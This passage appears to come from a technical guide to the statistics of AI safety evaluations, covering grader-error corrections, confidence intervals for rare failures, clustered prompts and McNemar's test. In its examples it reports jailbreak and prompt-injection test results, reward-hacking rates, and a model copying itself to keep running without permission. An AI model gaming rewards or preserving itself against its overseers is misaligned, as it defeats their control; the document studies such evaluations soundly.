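Suppose the human labels for round A include the 300 safe answers above and 50 unsafe answers, of which the grader caught 45. The corrected rate then has a standard error of 1.23 points, up from 0.88 for the uncorrected rate. The limited number of prompts accounts for about 64% of the variance, the FPR for about 34% and the TPR for just over 1%. With the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues recommend, the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 5.7%.

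More human labels should therefore go to safe answers. Lee and colleagues suggest first labeling about ten answers of each type to get rough error rates, then dividing the remaining labels to keep the interval short. For round A, their rule means labeling roughly nine safe answers for every unsafe one.

In one study's simulations, with a grader of sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7, the usual confidence interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true value, except at a few particular true rates. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. But in the study's test on human preferences between chatbot answers, none of the seven graders was good enough for the corrected estimate to beat an estimate from the same number of human labels alone, though one grader was good enough on an easier task.

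Suppose that failures are rare, with a true rate of 3%, that the TPR is 0.90, and that machine labels are unlimited and free. The grader then improves on human labels alone only if its FPR is below about 2.1%. Above that, it is better to ignore the grader and use the share of unsafe answers that people found in a random sample.

### Certifying a rate below a limit

A developer may only want to know whether a model's failure rate is below a fixed limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that allows for grader errors. The test assumes that the model's true failure rate is at or above the limit, and certifies the model only if the observed rate is low enough to make that assumption implausible.

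Suppose the limit is 5% and the grader has the error rates estimated above. By the error formula, a model with a true rate of 5% has an expected observed rate of 5.8%. The test then subtracts a safety margin for the uncertainty from the number of prompts, the TPR and the FPR. With 500 prompts and a 5% risk of certifying a model exactly at the limit, the margin is about 2.0 points. The model passes if its observed rate is below 3.7%, which means 18 failures or fewer. Round A had 20 failures, so it doesn't pass.

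That threshold applies only to this grader. The grader in round B misses more failures, so if the true rate were 5%, the expected observed rate would be only 3.2%. If that grader's error rates were estimated from the same number of human labels, the threshold would be about 1.7%, or 8 failures. Round B had 10 failures, so it would not pass either.

The researchers warn that the test's approximations become less reliable when failures are rare or the human-labeled sample is very small. An FPR estimated from four errors is close to those conditions. Their main simulation used a limit of 25% and 10,000 machine-labeled answers, which are much easier conditions than those in most safety suites.

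In experiments on toxic comments, hate speech and model answers, the test certified acceptable models more often than using human labels alone did, but only when the grader was reliable. Methods based on prediction-powered inference usually did even better, though they give less information about the kinds of mistakes the grader makes.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference estimates the grader's average error and subtracts it, without first estimating the TPR and FPR. Suppose a tester has 5,500 answers from one model and can pay people to label 500 of them.

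1. The tester picks 500 answers at random and has people label them. They find 15 unsafe answers, or 3.0%.
2. The grader labels the same 500 answers and flags 20, or 4.0%. It is right about 13 of those and misses 2 of the 15 unsafe answers.
3. The grader's rate on this sample is therefore 1.0 point too high.
4. The grader labels the other 5,000 answers and flags 220, or 4.4%. Subtracting 1.0 point gives an estimate of 3.4%.

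The standard error of this estimate is 0.66 points, compared with 0.76 for the 500 human labels alone. The large set contributes very little uncertainty. Most of the uncertainty comes from the average error, which is based on only nine mistakes.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader less influence when it is less reliable. As Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes it, the estimate is

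*H* + λ × (*G*₁ − *G*₀),

where *H* is the unsafe rate that people found in the sample, *G*₀ is the grader's rate on that sample and *G*₁ is its rate on the large set. With λ = 1 this is the estimate above, and with λ = 0 it is the human rate alone. The tester chooses the λ that makes the variance smallest. In the example that is about 0.58, which gives 3.2% with a standard error of 0.54 points. People would have to label about 1,000 answers to reach that precision without the grader. If the grader were no better than chance, λ would be close to zero and the tester would lose almost nothing by including it.

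This works for any grader, as long as the human-labeled answers are a random sample from the same set as the rest. It does not work if the tester uses the average error from an earlier round and the failure rate has since changed. Suppose a grader has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 1.33% in both rounds, and the true failure rate falls from 3.0% to 0.75%. The grader's measured failure rate is 1.0 point too high in the first round and 1.25 points too high in the second, because the grader mislabels more safe answers and misses fewer unsafe ones. Reusing the first round's correction in the second would give 1.0% instead of 0.75%.

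Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen correction because it remains valid when only the share of unsafe answers changes. But it requires the TPR and FPR to stay the same, and they may not if the answers come from a different model.

### Choosing which answers people check

Many teams have people review only the answers the grader flagged, because most of the failures are there. This reveals the false alarms but, as in the audit, none of the missed failures, so the human-labeled sample has to include answers the grader passed.

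A simple random sample does that, but it contains few unsafe answers when failures are rare. It is often better to sample flagged and unflagged answers at different rates and then weight the results. The true rate is

*f* × *u*₁ + (1 − *f*) × *u*₀,

where *f* is the share of answers the grader flagged, *u*₁ is the share of flagged answers that people judge unsafe and *u*₀ is the share of unflagged answers that they judge unsafe.

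In round A, the tester could have people check all 20 flagged answers and a random sample of 100 of the other 480. Suppose they find 13 unsafe answers in the first group and 1 in the second. That one answer stands for 4.8 answers, because only 100 of the 480 were in the sample. The estimated total is 17.8 unsafe answers, or about 3.6% of the 500.

The weights matter just as much for the grader's error rates. People judged 7 flagged answers and 99 unflagged ones safe, which gives an unweighted FPR of 7/106, or 6.6%. But the 99 unflagged answers represent about 475, so the weighted FPR is about 1.5%. Weighting also lowers the TPR estimate from 13/14, or 93%, to 13/17.8, or 73%. Using the unweighted FPR in the Rogan-Gladen formula would give a negative failure rate, because 6.6% is higher than the observed rate of 4.0%.

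Even if all 100 sampled answers were safe, about 12 of the 480 unflagged answers could still be unsafe. Adding the 13 confirmed failures would make the true failure rate 5.0%. The size of the unflagged sample therefore limits how confidently a tester can claim that the true rate is as low as the observed one.

The people who label the sample should not see the grader's verdict or know which model wrote the answer, since either could influence them. They need the same definition of unsafe as the grader, and a rule agreed in advance for settling disagreements. Feng and colleagues add that a tester should use different answers to choose a grader and to measure its errors. If a tester tries ten rubrics on 100 answers and keeps the best one, that rubric's score on those answers will probably overstate its accuracy.

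### Why each model and round needs its own check

Human labels are expensive, and measuring a grader's error rates on one model and using them for every model would require fewer of them. Fiedler tested this shortcut on answers by two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to exam questions from MMLU-Pro. Two other language models graded the answers. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge rather than safety, but it has an answer key, so the true difference between the models is known.

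In biology, Gemma was truly 4.8 points better:

| Estimate of Gemma's lead in biology | Mistral Large as grader | Gemma 4 31B as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Raw grader labels | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, error rates shared between models | −33.0 points | −21.8 points |
| PPI++, separate human labels for each model | +14.9 points | +13.7 points |

The raw labels put the wrong model ahead, and the correction with shared error rates made the mistake much worse. All four of those estimates had 95% intervals that excluded zero, so a reader would have had no warning. Using separate labels for each model restored the right order but exaggerated Gemma's lead.

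The graders were much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Fiedler measures a grader's quality by *J* = TPR − FPR, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. In biology, Mistral Large had a *J* of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The Rogan-Gladen formula divides by *J*, so a low value magnifies any mismatch in the error rates.

A good safety grader would not fail this badly. With a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 1.33%, *J* is 0.89, so dividing by *J* barely magnifies the mismatch. But when failures are rare, even a small mismatch is large compared with the failure rates. If the grader's FPR is one percentage point higher on the new model than on the old one, and the tester uses the old FPR for both, the new model's corrected failure rate will be about 1.1 points too high, which is more than half of the gap between rounds A and B.

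Fiedler recommends publishing the grader's error rates and *J* for each model, along with the difference in *J* between the models, all with intervals. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, that is a strong warning against sharing error rates, but an interval that includes zero does not prove that sharing is safe. On the mathematics questions, all of the intervals for the difference included zero and the two models were almost tied, yet the correction with shared error rates still showed Qwen ahead by 5.7 or 8.9 points, with intervals that excluded zero. The grader can also make different kinds of error on two systems with the same *J*, as in the example with observed rates of 0.46 and 0.60, where *J* is 0.60 for both.

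A new round may need a new check even if the model name is the same, because the developer may have updated the model or the grader, or changed a system prompt in a way that affects answer style.

Checking whether a grader makes errors at the same rate on two models can take many human labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false positive rates of 0.5% and 1.5%, a tester would need about 1,550 safe answers from each model. For two rounds of 500 prompts, having people label all 1,000 answers would take fewer labels. Labeling a sample and correcting for the grader's errors becomes worthwhile when a suite produces many thousands of answers, but each model still needs its own random sample.

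## Uncertainty of a single failure rate

Round A had 20 failures on 500 prompts, a failure rate of 4.0%. The uncertainty in that rate depends partly on whether the tester wants to know the true rate for those 500 prompts or for the wider population they came from.

### The same prompts or new ones

If the 500 prompts are a fixed list, as in an acceptance test, only the randomness of the model's answers adds uncertainty. If the model answers each prompt once and *p*ᵢ is its failure probability on prompt *i*, the standard error of the failure rate is

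√( Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) ) / *n*.

This is 0.88 percentage points if every prompt fails 4% of the time, 0.63 points if 40 prompts fail half the time and the rest never do, and zero if the same 20 prompts always fail.

If the tester is asking about the wider population of prompts, the choice of prompts also adds uncertainty, and the standard error is 0.88 points in all three cases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* takes this view, treating the questions in a test as a random sample from an unseen "super-population" of questions. This lets the tester draw conclusions about the skill behind the score.

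The fixed-list view suits a check that known failures no longer occur. A claim such as "the model refuses 96% of requests for help with fraud" is about a population, as are most claims in system cards. If people wrote the prompts by hand, the interval describes at best how much the rate would vary if they wrote another 500 in the same way.

### Intervals for rare failures

The textbook interval, 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed rate, works well for rates near 50% but badly near 0% and 100%. With one failure in 500 prompts, it runs from −0.2% to 0.6%, even though a failure rate cannot be negative. With no failures in 500 prompts, it has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never fails.

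The trouble comes from calculating the standard error at the observed rate. In 1927, the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed asking which true rates θ are compatible with the data, and calculating the standard error separately for each candidate θ. A candidate stays in the interval if the observed rate is within *z* = 1.96 of its own standard errors. With *p̂* for the observed rate, solving for θ gives

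[ *p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For round A, the interval is centered at 4.35% with a half-width of 1.75 points, so it runs from 2.6% to 6.1%. For round B, with 10 failures, it runs from 1.1% to 3.6%. Both intervals extend further above the observed rate than below it because the observed rates are close to zero and a failure rate can't be negative.

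The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids the normal curve altogether. Its lower limit is the true rate at which *k* or more failures would occur only 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which *k* or fewer would. Write *B*(*q*; *a*, *b*) for the value below which a share *q* of a beta distribution lies (a flexible distribution for quantities between 0 and 1). The limits are then

*B*(0.025; *k*, *n* − *k* + 1) and *B*(0.975; *k* + 1, *n* − *k*),

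with the lower limit set to zero if *k* is zero.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution representing what the tester believed about the true failure rate before the round. If the prior is a beta distribution with parameters *a* and *b*, then after *k* failures in *n* prompts the updated distribution is a beta with parameters *a* + *k* and *b* + *n* − *k*. The interval covers the middle 95% of the updated distribution. Setting *a* = *b* = 1 makes every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely at the start.

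| Failures in 500 | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Bayesian, *a* = *b* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.8% | 0% to 0.7% | 0% to 0.7% |
| 1 | −0.2% to 0.6% | 0.0% to 1.1% | 0.0% to 1.1% | 0.0% to 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.8% to 3.2% | 1.1% to 3.6% | 1.0% to 3.6% | 1.1% to 3.6% |
| 20 | 2.3% to 5.7% | 2.6% to 6.1% | 2.5% to 6.1% | 2.6% to 6.1% |

The three alternatives give nearly the same interval here, so choosing among them matters much less than avoiding the textbook formula. The Clopper-Pearson interval is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time. It is usually somewhat wider as a result, but the guarantee suits a developer who has to certify a limit. Wilson's interval contains the true rate about 95% of the time on average, but less often for some true rates.

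Of the three intervals, only the Bayesian one can be read the way people usually want, as a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true rate. That probability depends on the prior. With no failures in 500 prompts, changing *a* and *b* from 1 to 0.5, another common choice, lowers the upper limit from 0.73% to 0.50%. With 20 failures, the same change has little effect. A developer should therefore choose the prior before seeing the results, especially if it expects very few failures.

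### The dispute over the central limit theorem

The textbook interval relies on the central limit theorem, which states that the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal curve. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends that testers use this theorem to calculate their standard errors. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, argue that these error bars are too small for short tests.

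The two positions conflict less than that title suggests, because Miller also applies the theorem only to tests with a large number of questions. For safety suites, however, the number of prompts is a poor guide to whether the test is large enough. With 50 failures in 100 prompts, the textbook interval is 40.2% to 59.8% and Wilson's is 40.4% to 59.6%. With 500 prompts and a true failure rate of 0.2%, the model will record no failures about 37% of the time, and the textbook interval will then be a single point at zero, which excludes the true rate. Overall, the interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time. A common rule of thumb is to use the textbook interval only when there are at least ten failures and ten passes, which round B only just meets.

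An extreme case comes from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which the company Reflection describes its open-weight model Beam. In a trial of how much models help novices plan dangerous laboratory work, ten people used a competing model, Kimi K3. Eight scored zero and one scored 56, and the average across all ten was 6.6. A textbook interval around that average would run from about −4 to 18, although no score could be negative. Reflection warns that one outlier drives the result.

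Some testers use the bootstrap instead. A script draws 500 results at random from the 500 recorded ones, putting each back before the next draw, and calculates the failure rate. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the rates is the interval. According to *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, this is unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimate is complicated. Like the textbook formula, the bootstrap also fails when all 500 results are passes, because every redraw then contains only passes and the interval has zero width.

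### What zero failures can prove

If the true failure rate is θ, the chance of no failures on *n* independent prompts is (1 − θ)^*n*. The largest rate that would still produce a clean round at least 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − θ)^*n* = 0.05,

which is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A clean round on 500 prompts is therefore compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 6,000 unsafe answers.

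(The upper limits in the table are slightly higher because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% of the probability above its upper limit. The rule of three leaves 5%.)

A tester needs about 3,000 prompts without a failure to support an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate. OpenAI estimated 47 harassment violations per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and showing that a model does better than that would take about 6,400 replies without a violation. On 500 prompts, one failure raises the limit from 0.6% to about 0.9%.

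### Two clean records on FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026 the research non-profit FAR.AI tested how well four leading models resist adversarial prompts about weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes 67 building blocks that can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. FAR.AI tried 1,000 combinations assembled at random and 500 composed with expert guidance. An attack counted as "universal" if it succeeded on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five fields.

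| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 expert-guided ones |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The paper reports 95% Wilson intervals. For the random attacks, the formula gives 5.0% to 8.0% for Grok 4.5 and 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the two models with no universal attacks, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3%. This limit applies to attacks that the same random procedure would produce. It holds even though many of these attacks share building blocks, as long as the researchers drew each combination independently.

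With an upper limit of 0.3%, up to 300,000 of the 100 million combinations could still be universal against Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if every combination was equally likely to be drawn. A model could also give many unsafe answers and still have a count of zero, because the count is of attacks rather than answers, and an attack that succeeded on 70% of the requests in every field would not be included.

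The 0.3% bound does not carry over to attacks chosen by experts. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert-guided attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46.2% and 1.8%. For a result of 0 out of 500 expert-guided attacks, the rule of three would give 0.6%, but that number would not limit what other experts could find, because the experts did not draw their attacks at random. The researchers did not tune the expert-guided set to any one model and left out methods that adapt to a model's responses.

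Still, 500 failed attacks by people who usually succeeded against Grok 4.5 are good evidence that the two clean models are much harder to break. Timm and colleagues also found that random and expert-guided attacks tended to succeed on the same combinations of model and field, with a rank correlation of 0.93 over ten combinations. They conclude that experts exploit the weaknesses random search already reveals. But all ten involve Grok or Gemini, so they can't show whether this holds for a model on which random search has found nothing.

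### Prompts that fail together

All the intervals so far assume that the prompts are independent. But many suites contain prompt families, or clusters in statistical terms, whose members share a template, topic or source. A model that fails one prompt in a family is more likely to fail the others.

Suppose a suite has 50 families of ten prompts. If the 20 failures fill two whole families, the tester has found two weaknesses. If they fall in 20 different families, the tester has found 20. The failure rate is 4.0% in both cases, but the uncertainty is very different. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends the clustered standard error for such data. In simplified form, it is

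(1/*n*) √( Σ_c [ Σ_i (*s*_ic − *s̄*) ]² ),

where *s*_ic is 1 if prompt *i* in family *c* fails and 0 if it passes, and *s̄* is the overall failure rate. The inner sum adds up how far each family's results are from the average. If failures bunch together, some of these sums become large, and squaring makes them larger still. The clustered standard error is 2.77 points when the failures fill two families and 0.69 when they are spread over 20. The ordinary formula gives 0.88 in both cases.

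To plan a suite, a tester can use the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC.

Here *m* is the number of prompts in each family, and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts from the same family. The formula follows from the variance of a family's total, which contains *m* terms for single prompts and *m*(*m* − 1) terms for pairs, with each pair term ICC times as large as a single-prompt term. The design effect is 1 when outcomes within a family are unrelated (ICC = 0) and *m* when they always match (ICC = 1), so that each family counts as one prompt.

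With ten prompts per family and an ICC of 0.3, the design effect is 3.7. Round A's 500 prompts then carry about as much information as 135 independent ones. Using 135 in Wilson's formula gives an approximate interval of 1.8% to 8.8% instead of 2.6% to 6.1%.

Real tests show effects of this size. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* compares ordinary and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests of ability:

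| Test | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (several questions per passage) | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (mathematics problems in several languages) | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H (several questions per passage) | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

MGSM has 250 problems, each in ten languages. Its clustered standard error is 1.88 times the standard error that assumes independent questions, which means a design effect of about 3.5 and an intraclass correlation of about 0.28. Its 2,500 questions therefore give about as much precision as 700 independent ones. A safety suite that translates each harmful request into several languages could have the same problem.

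Rewordings of the same question also form a family. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses two sets of 30 questions, with six paraphrases of each question, and treats the question as the independent unit. Its bootstrap resamples whole questions with all their paraphrases. If the ICC were 0.5, the 180 paraphrases in a set would provide about as much information as 51 independent prompts.

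Clustering also makes the rule of three less reliable. In a prompt-injection test in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 had no failures in 949 episodes. Treating the episodes as independent gives an upper limit of 0.3%. But they reuse 97 user tasks, and if all the episodes built on one task tend to fail together, the limit could be as high as 3/97, or 3.1%. Every episode also used the same attack template, so the test cannot give a limit for other templates, and Reflection rightly cautions that the result is not a zero failure rate against other attacks.

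### Twenty-five scenarios

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison of models on 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. iAfrica, drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, gives rates across 25 scenarios of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5.

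Suppose the testers ran each scenario 40 times, for 1,000 runs per model. Rates of 0.8% and 4.1% would mean 8 and 41 cases of reward hacking. If the runs were independent, the Wilson intervals would be 0.4% to 1.6% and 3.0% to 5.5%, and GPT-6.2 Astra would look clearly better.

However, each of the 25 scenarios makes up 4% of the total. A model that always cheats in one scenario and almost never in the other 24 scores about 4.1%, and one that cheats in a single scenario a fifth of the time scores 0.8%. The whole gap could therefore come from one scenario. A tester who built 25 new scenarios might include no such loophole, or three.

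If a model always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others, the standard error of its cheating rate over the population of scenarios is 3.9 percentage points, compared with 0.6 if the runs were independent. Running each scenario 400 times instead of 40 would leave the standard error at 3.9 points, because the extra runs only make the estimate more precise for these 25 scenarios. Spreading the original 1,000 runs over 250 scenarios would reduce it to about 1.2 points, if the model still always cheated in 4% of scenarios and never in the rest.

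The larger gaps in the tracker are more reliable. xAI's Grok 4.7 had a rate of 50.9%. If every scenario counts equally, it must have cheated in at least 13 of the 25, so one or two unlucky scenarios can't explain the difference from 4.1%. Gray Swan could show whether the gaps between the top places are reliable by publishing each model's rate in each scenario, which would also let readers compare the models scenario by scenario.

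Failures do concentrate like this in practice. Reflection tested whether Beam would keep itself running without permission, using three scenarios with 20 simulated episodes each. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a rate of 0.3, all of it from one scenario in which Beam began copying itself elsewhere so that a copy could finish its job. If all 60 episodes counted and were independent, 18 failures would give an interval of 20% to 42%. Treating the result as one failed scenario out of three gives 6% to 79%. Reflection's description of what Beam did in that scenario is more useful than either interval.

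### Hierarchical models

A tester who wants a rate for each family as well as for the whole suite has a choice between two poor options. Calculating each family's rate separately gives very noisy results, since ten prompts can hardly distinguish 5% from 20%. Pooling all the prompts hides real differences. A hierarchical model is a compromise that estimates the families' rates together. A simple version is

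log-odds of failure in family *j* = α + *u*_j, with *u*_j drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

α is the overall level, *u*_j is how far family *j* differs from it, and σ measures how much families differ in general. A Bayesian version adds priors for α and σ and estimates all the parameters together from the data. The more similar the families' results are, the smaller the estimate of σ and the more closely the model pulls the families' estimates together.

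Suppose earlier rounds suggest that families' failure rates follow a beta distribution with parameters 0.4 and 9.6, which has an average of 4%. A family with *k* failures in ten prompts then gets an estimated rate of (0.4 + *k*)/20. This is 17% for a family with three failures, instead of the raw 30%, and 2% for a family with none, instead of 0%. The same distribution implies an ICC of 1/11, or about 0.09, so the spread between families also produces the design effect.

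The UK AI Security Institute's HiBayES is a framework for applying hierarchical Bayesian models to AI evaluations. A 2026 report from NIST, the US standards agency, also covers statistical models for AI evaluations. Hierarchical Bayesian models can handle families of unequal size, repeated answers and several levels of grouping, such as prompts within topics within languages. They can also give one interval for the families in the suite, treated as a fixed list, and a wider one for a new family from the same population.

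With only three scenarios, or even 25 with failures in one or two, the data contain little information about σ, so the model's interval for a new scenario depends heavily on the prior. The model also assumes that, before seeing the results, the tester has no reason to expect one family to be worse than another. If one family asks for weapons instructions and the rest ask for insults, lowering the weapons family's estimate from 30% to 17% could hide a serious problem. The tester can reduce this risk by modelling severe topics separately and reading every failure in them.

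### What a published margin covers

A plus-or-minus figure in a system card is hard to interpret without knowing how it was calculated. Suppose a developer reports a pass rate of 95% with a margin of 0.73 points, the largest margin in the Claude Fable 5.1 comparison described earlier. That margin implies about 3,400 independent prompts if it is the half-width of a 95% interval, but about 900 if it is one standard error. In the second case, the half-width of the 95% interval is almost twice the reported margin.

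Readers can compare the number of prompts implied by the margin with the number of distinct requests in the suite. If the suite has fewer, the developer has probably counted translations, rewordings or repeated answers as independent prompts. Anthropic's July 2026 evaluation could have this problem if it repeats the same requests across its seven languages. Its margins for suicide and self-harm conversations are much wider, at 9 to 14 points. If these are 95% margins, they imply only about 45 to 115 independent conversations.

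A margin of error calculated only from pass and fail labels does not include systematic grading errors. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* is unusually clear about such limits. To compare two models, Reflection uses a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks and keeps repeated attempts at a task together. The company states that the resulting intervals reflect the choice of tasks but not grading errors or the variation that retraining the model would produce.

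*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors from typical language-model evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. Taken literally, the correct standard error is 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported one, so Round A's standard error of 0.88 points would become 1.5 to 2.2 points. The ratios of 3.05, 1.88 and 1.10 for the three tests of ability show that ignoring clusters can alone cause an error of this size, but they vary too much for a single correction factor. A tester has to calculate the clustered standard error for each suite, which requires recording each prompt's family.

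## Testing for a change when the prompts stay the same

If rounds A and B use the same 500 prompts, the tester has two results for every prompt. A test based only on the totals, 20 failures in round A and 10 in round B, leaves out which prompts changed result between rounds.

### What the totals show

The p-value of 0.06 given earlier comes from an unpaired comparison, which treats the two rounds as independent samples. The standard error of the difference is then √(SE_A² + SE_B²), or 1.08 points, so the 2.0-point drop is 1.86 standard errors (*z* = 1.86).

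A reader who has only the published failure rates can't do better than the unpaired comparison. It is also the right comparison if each model answered its own random set of prompts from the same population.

### Results prompt by prompt

Suppose the tester lines up the two rounds and finds this:

| | Passes in B | Fails in B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes in A | 476 | 4 | 480 |
| Fails in A | 14 | 6 | 20 |
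| Total | 490 | 10 | 500 |

Eighteen prompts are discordant, meaning they pass in one round and fail in the other. Six fail in both rounds. If the two models' failures were unrelated, we would expect only 0.4 shared failures (500 × 4% × 2%), so some of the same requests are clearly hard for both models.

A paired comparison uses the difference on each prompt: 1 for the 14 prompts that fail only in A, −1 for the four that fail only in B, and 0 for the rest. Write *b* for the 14 and *c* for the four. The average difference is (*b* − *c*)/*n*, or 2.0 points, and its standard error is

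√( [ (*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)² ] / *n* ).

The standard error is 0.84 points instead of 1.08, so the 95% interval for the drop is about 0.35 to 3.65 points and no longer includes zero.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives an equivalent formula, √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × *r*), where *r* is the correlation between the two models' results on the same prompts. Here *r* is 0.41. If a developer publishes *r* with the two standard errors, outsiders can do the paired calculation without seeing the prompts.

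With only 18 discordant prompts, the simple interval is a rough approximation. *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) uses Toshiro Tango's interval, which applies Wilson's idea to paired differences. For the running example, it gives 0.4 to 3.9 points.

### Why overlapping intervals did not settle it

The interval for round A alone, 2.6% to 6.1%, overlaps the one for round B, 1.1% to 3.6%, but this doesn't show that the rates are the same. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, lists that inference among common misreadings of confidence intervals. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, on household health surveys, explains that if two 95% intervals don't overlap, a formal test would give a p-value below 5%, but overlapping intervals don't imply a p-value above 5%.

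Two textbook intervals stop overlapping only when the gap exceeds 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B), which is 2.9 points here. The unpaired test has a lower threshold, about 2.1 points, because chance is unlikely to push one rate far up while pushing the other far down. The paired test's threshold is lower still, about 1.7 points, because a hard prompt tends to raise both failure counts and so cancels out of the difference. The observed gap of 2.0 points exceeds only the paired test's threshold.

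### McNemar's test

The psychologist Quinn McNemar published the standard test for paired pass-or-fail results in 1947. The exact version works as follows:

1. Count the prompts that fail only in A (14) and only in B (4).
2. Set aside the prompts with the same result in both rounds, since they add equally to both failure counts.
3. If neither model is more likely to fail, each discordant prompt is equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The probability of four or fewer heads in 18 tosses is 0.015.
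4. Double it, because a split of 4 to 14 would have been just as surprising. The p-value is 0.03.

The same two failure rates can give very different p-values, depending on how many failures the rounds share:

| Fail in both rounds | Fail only in A | Fail only in B | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 14 | 4 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 0.10 |

The exact test is conservative. With 18 discordant prompts, a split of 14 to 4 gives a two-sided p-value of 0.031, and a split of 13 to 5 gives 0.096. No p-value lies between these, so a tester who uses a threshold of 0.05 runs a 3.1% risk of a false alarm. With five or fewer discordant prompts, the p-value can't fall below 0.05 even if all of them change in the same direction. Safety suites with pass rates near 100% often have that few discordant prompts.

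*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compares several versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs each. At a nominal 5% significance level, the exact test had an average false-alarm rate of only 2.0%. The asymptotic version compares (*b* − *c*)/√(*b* + *c*) with a normal curve. Its false-alarm rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, but never exceeded 5.4%. The mid-p version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. Its false-alarm rate never exceeded 5%, and it needed fewer pairs than the exact test to detect the same difference.

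For the running example, the mid-p version gives a p-value of 0.019 and the asymptotic version gives 0.018. Fagerland and colleagues advise against ever reporting the exact test or the asymptotic test with a continuity correction. *evalci* offers only those two, using the exact test below 25 discordant pairs and the corrected asymptotic test above. A developer who wants a guaranteed limit on false alarms may still prefer the exact test, but should choose a version before seeing the results, because switching afterwards can move a p-value across the threshold.

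### Detecting a degraded model

In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) adapt McNemar's test to a problem much like a safety regression. Companies cut the cost of running a model with methods such as quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely, and they need to know whether the cheaper version is worse.

The test is exact and one-sided. It gives the probability that at least *b* of the *b* + *c* discordant questions would be ones that only the old version got right, if the two versions were equally good. Testing only for degradation halves the p-value when accuracy falls, but the test can't detect an improvement.

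Kübler and colleagues ran it on variants of four open models, using six ability tests with 25,282 questions in total. They combined the six tests into one verdict in three ways: pooling all the questions, looking for the single worst test, and combining the six p-values. In simulations with no real change, each method raised a false alarm in about 5% of cases or fewer. The researchers flag a model if any of the three methods gives a p-value below 0.05, which could in principle allow up to 15% false alarms, although the simulated rate was lower.

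They also tried four changes on the smallest model that in theory should make no difference, such as repeating the same command or using different hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and the method flagged none of the four changes.

The smallest drop highlighted in the study is 0.3 points. On 20,282 questions, the original model alone was right on 453 and the modified version alone on 395, for a pooled p-value of 0.025. This result is borderline, because a two-sided test would have given 0.05 and the study included 13 modified versions. Another version of the same model dropped by 0.6 points with a p-value of about 0.00001, which is much more convincing. A safety test with a few hundred prompts is unlikely to detect drops this small. If the results differ on 18 of 500 prompts, the one-sided test needs a split of at least 13 to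 5, or a gap of 1.6 points, to reach significance at the 0.05 level.

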